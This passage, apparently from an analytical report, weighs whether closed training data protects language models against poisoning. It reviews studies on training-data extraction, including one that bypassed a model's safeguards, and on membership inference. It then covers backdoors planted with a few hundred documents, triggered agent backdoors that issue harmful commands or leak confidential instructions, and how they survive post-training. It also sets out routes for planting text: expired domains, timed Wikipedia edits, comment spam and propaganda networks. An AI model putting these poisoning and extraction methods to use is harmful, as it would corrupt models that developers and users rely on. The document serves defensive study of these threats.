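Any protection from secrecy lasts only as long as outsiders can't work out what the data contains. Language models memorise part of their training text, and users can sometimes extract it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word. They confirmed the passages by finding them in public collections of web text, so they could verify only material that was already public.

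Two later commercial models, both from 2025, also leaked training text, though unevenly. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. They recovered about 4% of it from GPT-4.1.

Extraction works best on text that occurs many times in the training data, such as famous books. It can prove that a company trained on a particular source, but an attacker could often have guessed that, and it doesn't reveal what the whole dataset looks like.

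An attacker might settle for learning whether the training data includes one particular text. This is called membership inference, and the usual method checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. It performs poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public, so they could check the results. Most attacks barely beat guessing. Large models are typically trained on a text only once or a few times, which leaves little trace of it. Some earlier attacks appeared to succeed because the texts inside and outside the training data came from different periods, and the attacks were detecting the difference in date.

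*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger attack that involves training many comparison models. The attack reliably beat guessing, but not by much, and few attackers could afford to do the same for a commercial model.

Closed data prevents an attacker from confirming that a particular comment entered the training set. The attacker can still test a backdoor by typing its trigger into the released model, but if the test fails, they can't tell whether the company dropped the text or the model didn't learn from it.

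An attacker can learn a little more from crawlers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit Common Crawl publish the names of their crawlers (GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot) so that website owners can refuse them. A site's owner can check the server logs to see which pages a crawler fetched. An attacker who can only post comments on the site can't see those logs, but can rule out some sites by reading their public robots.txt files, which list the crawlers they refuse. Neither the logs nor these files show whether a page survived filtering, and not every crawler identifies itself.

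### What the law makes companies disclose

Two laws now require companies to describe their training data in public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, a provider has to name its crawlers, the periods when they ran and the large public datasets it used. It also has to list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission enforce it from August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.

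California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems offered to the public in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. They don't have to list domains. xAI challenged the law in federal court in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets.

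Neither law requires anyone to publish the documents, so a company can comply with both and keep its dataset closed. An attacker may learn from an EU summary which sites are worth trying, but most sites near the top of the list are probably large and well known, and the attacker could have found them in a public crawl. The buyer of a model arguably gains more, because they can see from a list of domains whether the company relied on forums, wikis and other sites that accept text from strangers.

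### Open and closed data compared

Publishing a dataset helps attackers in some ways. Developers of open-data models reveal their exact sources and release their filtering tools. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this information to refine planted text until it passes the filters, but they leave open how large the advantage would be. Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy any that have lapsed. After each release, an attacker can also search the files to see which planted items got in and use the results to improve the next attempt.

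A closed company withholds most of that feedback, which is probably the best security argument for secrecy. The advantage shrinks if the company's methods resemble published ones. The attacker Graf and colleagues describe can test the poison against publicly released filters while writing it. The open pipeline then stands in for the closed one, much as public data stands in for private data. These tests will mislead the attacker to the extent that the company crawls and filters differently, which Graf and colleagues acknowledge the large laboratories may do.

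Open datasets help defenders because people outside the company can inspect them. If a model behaves strangely after a certain phrase, any researcher can search the dataset for that phrase, find the documents that contain it and warn others who trained on them. With a closed dataset, only the company can do this, and customers have to trust what it reports. The benefit of openness is limited because researchers still have to think of what to search for.

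A company can get part of this benefit without publishing anything by letting a few outside auditors search its data under a confidentiality agreement. Attackers would learn nothing new, and customers would no longer have to rely entirely on the company's own account of its data.

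## How many poisoned examples are needed, and whether the effect lasts

A company that trains a model on trillions of words can argue that anything one outsider contributes will be too diluted to affect the model. This argument relies on size rather than secrecy, since a public dataset of the same size would dilute poison just as well. But it is the main support for the premise that an attacker must change a sizeable share of the data. It holds only if an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number.

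### Share and count in numbers

The table shows how much the two possibilities differ. The last column uses 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The 10-trillion-token dataset is hypothetical.

| Size of the training data | Poison needed at a 0.1% share | Poison needed at a 0.001% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
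| 6 billion tokens | 6 million tokens | 60,000 tokens | 0.007% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | 2.6 million tokens | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | 0.000004% |

An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset has to get about six million documents of that length into it. If 250 documents are enough for a dataset of any size, one person could write them, but the attacker would have to plant more than 250 because the company won't collect and keep them all.

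A crude counting model shows why some attacks might depend on the share and others on the count. Suppose a model predicts purely from frequencies. A certain phrase occurs in m of the clean documents, and gibberish never follows it there. The attacker adds k documents in which gibberish always follows it. The model then expects gibberish after the phrase with probability

```
k / (m + k)
```

The total number of clean documents doesn't appear in this formula. If the attacker invented the phrase, m is zero and the probability is 1, however large the dataset is. If the phrase is the name of a common drug, m grows with the dataset. With 10,000 planted documents, the probability is about 17% if there are 50,000 clean documents about the drug, but about 2% if there are 500,000. If the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, every clean document dilutes the poison, so only the poisoned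 share of the whole dataset matters.

Real networks don't store counts of their training examples, and they can lose patterns that rarely appear in the training data. A backdoor might therefore need some minimum number of poisoned examples, and perhaps more in a longer training run. Only experiments can determine whether either is true.

### The experiments with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and trained three models for each combination of model size,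 dataset size and number of poisoned documents.

They chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured once the model has been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, an increase large enough that the text was noticeably garbled.

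With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack was no weaker when the share was more than 20 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, especially with 500 documents.

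The larger models in this experiment were also trained on more data, and the effects of model size and data could cancel out. More clean data may dilute the poison, while a larger model may learn more from each example. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because they change the amount of data but not the model size. The poison worked about equally well in these runs too, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

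A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with published mid-training checkpoints. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and added a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

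The attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but how they were distributed across batches also had some effect. During training, a model updates its parameters once per batch of examples, and when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the attack needed more of them. They suspect the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They don't expect this effect to matter much in a real attack, where few poisoned documents would land in the same batch.

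### Mixing suspect data into a larger clean set

The dilution argument also applies to fine-tuning. A company that has bought 1,000 sample answers from a vendor it doesn't fully trust might mix them with 100,000 of its own, hoping to weaken the effect of any poison.

Souly and colleagues tested something close to this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. They fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests but to comply when a trigger followed the request, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. How often the backdoor worked still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to its parameters. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned without poison.

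This range of dilution is wider than in the pretraining runs, and the model's size stayed fixed. But the hundredfold increase in clean data came only from harmless instructions. The number of harmful requests with a proper refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company could prevent the backdoor by adding many more refusals. It also tested only training on sample answers. Preference tuning may be harder to poison, since the annotators simulated by Rando and Tramèr had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons for the attack to work.

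### Damage that does shrink with the share

An attacker may not want a backdoor at all and may simply want to make a competitor's model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this case. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was poisoned, then compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poison share, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

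```
Δ ≈ C · ε^a
```

where C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. Because a is positive, the damage shrinks as the share falls, and an attacker with a fixed amount of text does less damage to a larger dataset.

How quickly the damage shrinks as the share of poison, ε, falls depends on a. For a smooth training problem, Halder and colleagues prove that a should generally be 2. A well-trained model is at a point where its error is at a minimum. A small share of poison moves the model away from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the error rises with the square of that distance. With a = 2, one tenth of the poison would do one hundredth of the damage.

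The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they propose that this is because of rare examples. In their explanation, rare examples carry much of what there is to learn, and training limits how strongly any single example can influence the model. Loosening that limit lets the model learn more from rare examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence, and the best compromise depends on the poison share. In a simplified regression problem that they can solve exactly, a number q describes how common extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the numbers of parameters and examples grow together, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful compared with parameters. If q is 4, cutting the poison share to a tenth reduces the damage about 5-fold in the first case and about 32-fold in the second.

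It is still a hypothesis that language models behave like this regression problem. The fitted constants also changed with model size and during training, so a company can't use a small model to predict the damage to a large one. But the measurements do support the defenders of closed data on attacks meant to degrade a large model in general, since an outsider would probably have to supply a substantial part of its data. These experiments used larger poison shares than studies of backdoors do.

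### Changing answers about familiar subjects

Opinions and facts about familiar subjects fall between these cases. Graf and colleagues ran an experiment on rival brands such as Boeing and Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training data. They then compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size.

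At a fixed share of poisoned data, larger models trained on more poisoned tokens. At 0.001%, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 3.0 percentage points, while the largest trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. Comparing runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but a tenfold difference in share gives a rough test of whether the number or the share matters more. The token counts in the table are calculated from the model sizes.

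| Parameters | Poison share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift towards the attacker's brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

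In the first and last pairs, the shift was nearly the same although the poisoned share of the data differed tenfold. In the middle pair, the larger dataset seems to have weakened the poison. Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment for this comparison, and the models in each pair differ in size as well as data. Still, the figures suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters for brand preferences too, and more than the counting model would predict. Larger models may make up for dilution by learning more from each example.

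The 520,000 tokens for the largest model are close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. But the planted texts about brands averaged about 38 words, so the attacker would need to get roughly 10,000 of them into the training data, compared with 250 long documents for the backdoor. A document count can therefore be misleading when an attacker can only post short comments.

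Medical facts may be open to the same kind of attack. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Oermann and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where they did the work, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers. The usual tests of medical knowledge did not reveal which models had learned from the poisoned data.

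The false text made up only 0.001% of the training data, but the researchers aimed it at medical topics, and most of the Pile isn't about medicine. Text that is a tiny share of the whole dataset can be a large share of the documents about one treatment. The size of a company's dataset is therefore a poor guide to its safety, because even a vast dataset may contain very little about a rare disease or a small company. The study doesn't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, since it reports a share of a single dataset.

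### Whether post-training removes the effect

Most people use a model only after post-training, and companies often choose and check the data for that stage much more carefully than pretraining data. An outsider who can only add text to the web therefore needs the poisoning to survive a stage they can't influence.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, made the first direct test of this. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned 0.1% of the data, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and clean preference comparisons. They tried four attacks, three with a trigger and one without:

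- A trigger that produced gibberish still worked after post-training, on up to 100% of prompts.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its confidential instructions also survived. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it revealed more of them than a handwritten request did in clean models.
- False beliefs and product preferences, which needed no trigger, persisted as a consistent bias.
- A trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety.

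The last result may not mean that post-training removed the backdoor. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had seen only about 5% of the data used for a full training run, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. If so, they never properly learned the backdoor, but a more capable model might. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but they inserted theirs by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an outsider posting on the web can't do.

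Zhang and colleagues also tried the gibberish attack with smaller shares of poisoned data, and it clearly survived post-training at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, these shares are 1 million and 100,000 tokens. In the experiments with 250 documents, the attack failed with about 170,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000, which puts the threshold in the same range. All the models in the 2024 study were trained on the same amount of data, so the study alone can't show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned data or the amount.

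Brand preferences faded much more in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, at a poison share of 0.001%, fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the shift from 11.2 points to 2.3. With a hundred times as much poison, a share of 0.1%, the shift was larger before fine-tuning, at 19.0 points, but about the same afterward, at 2.6. Larger models also lost more of the effect. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

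These figures partly support the case for closed data. They suggest that a company can undo most of this kind of influence by fine-tuning on conversations it controls, even if it doesn't know about the planted text. The trend with size is also encouraging, because commercial models are much larger than those in this experiment. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, which would make it harder to filter out, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

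The evidence is thin, though. The test used 20 questions for each of three pairs of brands, so a difference of two or three points may be noise. The result also partly conflicts with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that beliefs and product preferences persisted after two stages of clean post-training. The two teams used different models and different fine-tuning data, and either could explain the disagreement. A company shouldn't assume that its own fine-tuning would remove a bias just because the fine-tuning in this test did.

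### Why triggered backdoors may last longer

A result about brand preference doesn't necessarily apply to backdoors. A brand preference appears in answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations trains the model on those questions. Even if no conversation mentions Boeing, the model may learn to compare things in a more balanced way. Clean conversations normally don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model can learn to answer every ordinary question well without being corrected for what it does after the trigger.

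In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, and planted a backdoor that made them run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put every model through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data.

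One version of the backdoor responded to a kind of text that a user's request might contain. In the largest model, it worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The other version needed a rare string and worked on only 10.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers counted a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The poisoned models never issued the command on the ordinary command-line tasks the researchers tested, and their abilities matched those of clean models.

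Model size had the opposite effect from the one Graf and colleagues saw. The stronger version worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest finished model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same data, so neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples can explain the increase. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The two experiments give some reason to expect that a brand preference is easier to remove from larger models and a triggered backdoor is harder to remove, although no team has yet compared the two in the same models.

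A backdoor can still fade with further training on clean text. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their German-switching models on clean text alone, the trigger went from working almost every time to working gradually less often. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they had only three such comparisons and did not draw a general rule from them. Post-training is much shorter than pretraining, so its clean data may not be enough to make a backdoor fade.

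### What the experiments leave open

Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, limits the figure of 250 documents to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

The agent experiments suggest that the amount of poison matters. Hu and colleagues repeated the weaker version of their attack on the largest model with less poison. At a 0.1% share, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts in the comparison run. At 0.01% it worked on 0.8%, and at 0.0005% (2,500 documents) it worked on 1.4%. The researchers attribute the slightly higher rate at the smallest share to chance, because they trained only one model at each level.

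Those 2,500 documents were short, about 500,000 tokens in all. The attacker therefore supplied slightly more text than in the experiments with 250 documents, but the backdoor rarely worked even with 32 attempts. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but an agent that millions of people use would give the backdoor many more than 32 chances to work, and a 1.4% rate could still do a lot of harm. The researchers didn't try these small amounts with the stronger version. Success also depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the documents. An alternative design reduced the stronger version's success rate from 92.7% to 3.2% at the same poison share, so a poison count means little without a description of the attack.

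It is also uncertain whether the count stays constant in much larger datasets. The largest dataset in the 250-document experiments was about 43 times the size of the smallest, and a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would be about 38 times larger again. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The full training run for OLMo, the open model that Zhang and colleagues used as their template, covers about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter version. If larger models offset the dilution of poisoned examples by learning more from each one, a smaller model with an unusually large dataset might be harder to poison than these experiments imply.

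Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a larger proportion of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison survives this stage. The stage might weaken a backdoor, as continued clean pretraining did, or strengthen one if planted text got into a source that the company considers high quality and shows to the model more often.

A company can measure some of this itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, using several proportions of poisoned data, and check which backdoors still work in the finished model. The results would apply to the company's own data, model size and post-training. A buyer who is told that the dataset is too big to poison can ask to see these results.

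## How much outside text reaches a private web corpus

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents, or 10,000 poisoned comments, still has to get them into the training data. For a web corpus (text collected from web pages), the attacker can post them online and wait for the company's crawler to copy them. This can work even if no outsider sees the company's copy.

### Lapsed addresses and scheduled copies

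*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases in which an attacker can be almost certain of getting data into a training set. In one, the dataset is only a list of web addresses, with a caption for the image at each address. Maintainers publish large image collections this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users must download the images themselves, perhaps years later, when some of the domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired name and put a different image at the old address, and later users will download that image instead.

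The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which expired ones were for sale. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is 40,000 images in a set of 400 million. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets, and 0.79% of the most exposed one. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. A buyer controls only the images, because the captions are fixed in the published list.

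This attack works because the attacker can read the list of addresses and users don't check that they are downloading the original pictures. Maintainers can let users check by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers warned their maintainers. A company that runs its own crawler and never publishes the addresses gives the attacker no list to read. It also stores each page when the crawler visits, so there is no later download to tamper with.

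An unpublished crawl therefore blocks the attack in its original form. This protection doesn't cover any part of a private dataset that the company downloaded from someone else's public list. An attacker could also buy an expired domain and hope the company's crawler comes back to it, but without the list they can't know whether it will.

Carlini and colleagues' other attack targets sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers there revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time would rarely be present when somebody copies the site. But Wikipedia regularly publishes a complete copy of itself, made by a program that goes through the articles in a predictable, documented order. An attacker can work out to the minute when the program will reach a particular article and change the text just before. The published copy will contain the edit even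 if volunteers undo it soon afterwards.

Keeping the dataset closed doesn't help against this, because Wikipedia sets the timetable for its official copies. A company that downloads one gets the same file as everyone else, including any malicious edits timed to be in it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy the articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert them. A company that crawls the live articles at unannounced times gets some of the same protection.

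### Estimating the inclusion probability

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a web corpus. According to Graf and colleagues, it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker can't tell in advance which of them a company will collect and keep. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on such pages by multiplying three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment got through the step before:

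```
P(included) = P(page takes comments)
            × P(comment survives text extraction)
            × P(page survives filtering)
```

Researchers examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

The researchers then replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of these pages, without posting anything on a live site. A program that removes menus and other clutter from a page and keeps the plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

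Finally, they applied the filters from Dolma 3. The first are simple rules, for example about a page's length, repetition and use of symbols. The next keeps only English text, and the last is a classifier that scores each page for quality. Together, the filters let through 5.5% of the pages. The table follows 100,000 pages through all the steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
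| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13%, or one page in 750. Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, though an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach that many documents.

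The filters in this pipeline remove about 94% of the pages that reach them, so an attacker has to plant comments on many more pages, but the filters hardly distinguish planted comments from genuine ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues consider insignificant. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a short comment on a decent page is usually kept or removed along with the page.

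In an experiment by Graf and colleagues, repeatedly rewording text didn't significantly raise its chance of surviving the filters. The AI model GPT-4.1 revised false and defamatory claims over several rounds and was told after each round which versions had survived. Knowing a company's secret filters may therefore do little to help an attacker choose wording. It could still help an attacker choose better pages, which the experiment didn't test.

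### How far the estimate can be trusted

The 0.13% figure describes one open pipeline, and a private one may differ. The probability for this route is zero if a company strips out comment sections before training, and higher than 0.13% if its filters are looser than Dolma 3's. Outsiders, including customers, can't tell which applies unless the company explains how it treats comments.

The first step probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because a saved page with a comment section may not publish a stranger's comment. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, only about 23% had a form that people could use without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators would lower it further, though saved pages don't show their effect. The crawler also has to visit after the comment appears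 and before anyone deletes it.

However, the estimate includes every page the attacker tries, and 96.6% of those have no comment section and can be skipped with almost no effort. About 4% of the comments the attacker manages to place would reach the training data.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Text advertisements seem unlikely to reach Common Crawl, although they look like an easier route because anyone can pay to put words on thousands of websites at once. Graf and colleagues found none in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because websites fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

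They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the ad slots filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents don't become part of the page's text. The few slots that did contain text held automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and nothing from an advertiser. Ad networks isolate ads this way for reasons unrelated to AI, and this incidental protection covers only ads from outside networks. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner chooses to publish.

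Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using about 250 to 300 poisoned pages of each kind that had already passed the filters. Random characters survived on 1.2% of the pages, and text that repeated an instruction word for word survived on 1.0%. A trigger string meant to unlock harmful answers survived on 6.7%, but the harmful answers themselves survived on 70%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived on 65.3%.

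Rewriting web pages before training removes the odd strings that many backdoors rely on but preserves most ordinary false statements. It complements fine-tuning on clean conversations, which seems to work better against biased opinions than against backdoors. Rewriting helps only if the company doesn't also train on the original pages.

### How many attempts an attack would take

If p is the inclusion probability, an attacker who wants n poisoned items in the training data has to try about n/p pages. The table shows the results for p = 0.13% and comments of about 50 tokens, roughly the length Graf and colleagues used. The last column counts only the pages that have a comment section.

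| Assumed requirement | Comments that must get in | Pages tried | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 items of any length | 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| 420,000 tokens, as in the 250 long documents | 8,400 | 6.5 million | 220,000 |
| 0.001% of 52 billion tokens | 10,400 | 8 million | 270,000 |
| 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens | 2 million | 1.5 billion | 52 million |

Graf and colleagues rely on the case in the first row. They argue that even if the inclusion probability were somewhat lower, the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated commenting can manage. At the 0.03% probability for pages that require no account, the attacker would have to try more than 800,000.

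But the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor, whose documents were more than 30 times as long as these comments. A comment is also only a small part of a page about something else. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would have any effect. If an attack requires the same amount of poisoned text in any form, the second row gives the better estimate, 6.5 million attempts.

The third row shows the amount of text that gave Graf and colleagues' largest model, trained on 52 billion tokens, a preference for the attacker's brand. Fine-tuning removed most of that preference. An attacker would need about 8 million attempts to get that much text into the corpus. Posting 270,000 comments would take a large spam campaign, but a determined group could probably run one.

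Keeping the same share in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 billion attempts. Each monthly release of Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The attacker would have to try about three quarters of the pages in a release and post 52 million comments, and someone would very likely notice.

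However, if the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the corpus, the 8 million attempts that were enough for the small corpus are also enough for the large one. The attack would then take a big spam campaign, whereas it would be practically impossible if share mattered. The experiments so far suggest that the number matters more, but none used anything close to 10 trillion tokens.

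### The Pravda network

An attacker can also publish text on its own websites rather than in other sites' comment sections. The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian sites that mostly republish posts from Telegram channels in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that investigates disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have no search function and many scroll badly, which suggests that they aren't mainly for human readers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

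People often cite the network as proof that outsiders have already poisoned commercial models. The main source is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories, using three styles of question, for a total of 450 responses. They reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the story in 48% of responses and gave no real answer in 18%, according to the text of the report in the AI Incident Database.

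The audit provides little evidence about training data. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, adds that seven of the ten chatbots directly cited the network's articles, which also suggests that the chatbots found the articles through a search.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged the figure of 33%. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and had failed to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a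 Pravda site, including four that did both.

All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. A person or chatbot searching for such a topic finds mainly the propaganda.

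This explains the citations convincingly, but it is weaker evidence that the network has had no effect on training. The researchers reason that if the network had deliberately influenced the models, its sites would appear in answers to all sorts of questions. But planted text should influence training most where little other text contradicts it, so the effects of poisoned training data could also appear mainly in answers on obscure topics.

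Gemini's results don't fit the search explanation neatly, because it gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims but never cited a Pravda site. It may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or made them up. The researchers didn't repeat the questions with search turned off, and they say they can't rule out invention. The study used 13 questions and models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence for or against training as the source.

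### Evidence about training from 2026

DFRLab's study looked at training data more directly. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those pages still make up only about 0.002% of a single monthly release, and less of the archive as a whole. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but it has no measurement to support such confidence.

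DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base by giving the model the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda this way because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. But the model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The article came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster and the phone numbers in some companies' paid announcements.

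Meta has published Llama's parameters but not its training data, so the test shows that outside text, including text that people had paid to distribute, got through the company's filters and into a closed dataset. It doesn't show that any of this text changed the views the model expresses, because a model can reproduce an article and still contradict it when a user asks about the subject.

Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Common Crawl had archived only empty pages from a group of pro-Chinese sites, because their articles load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

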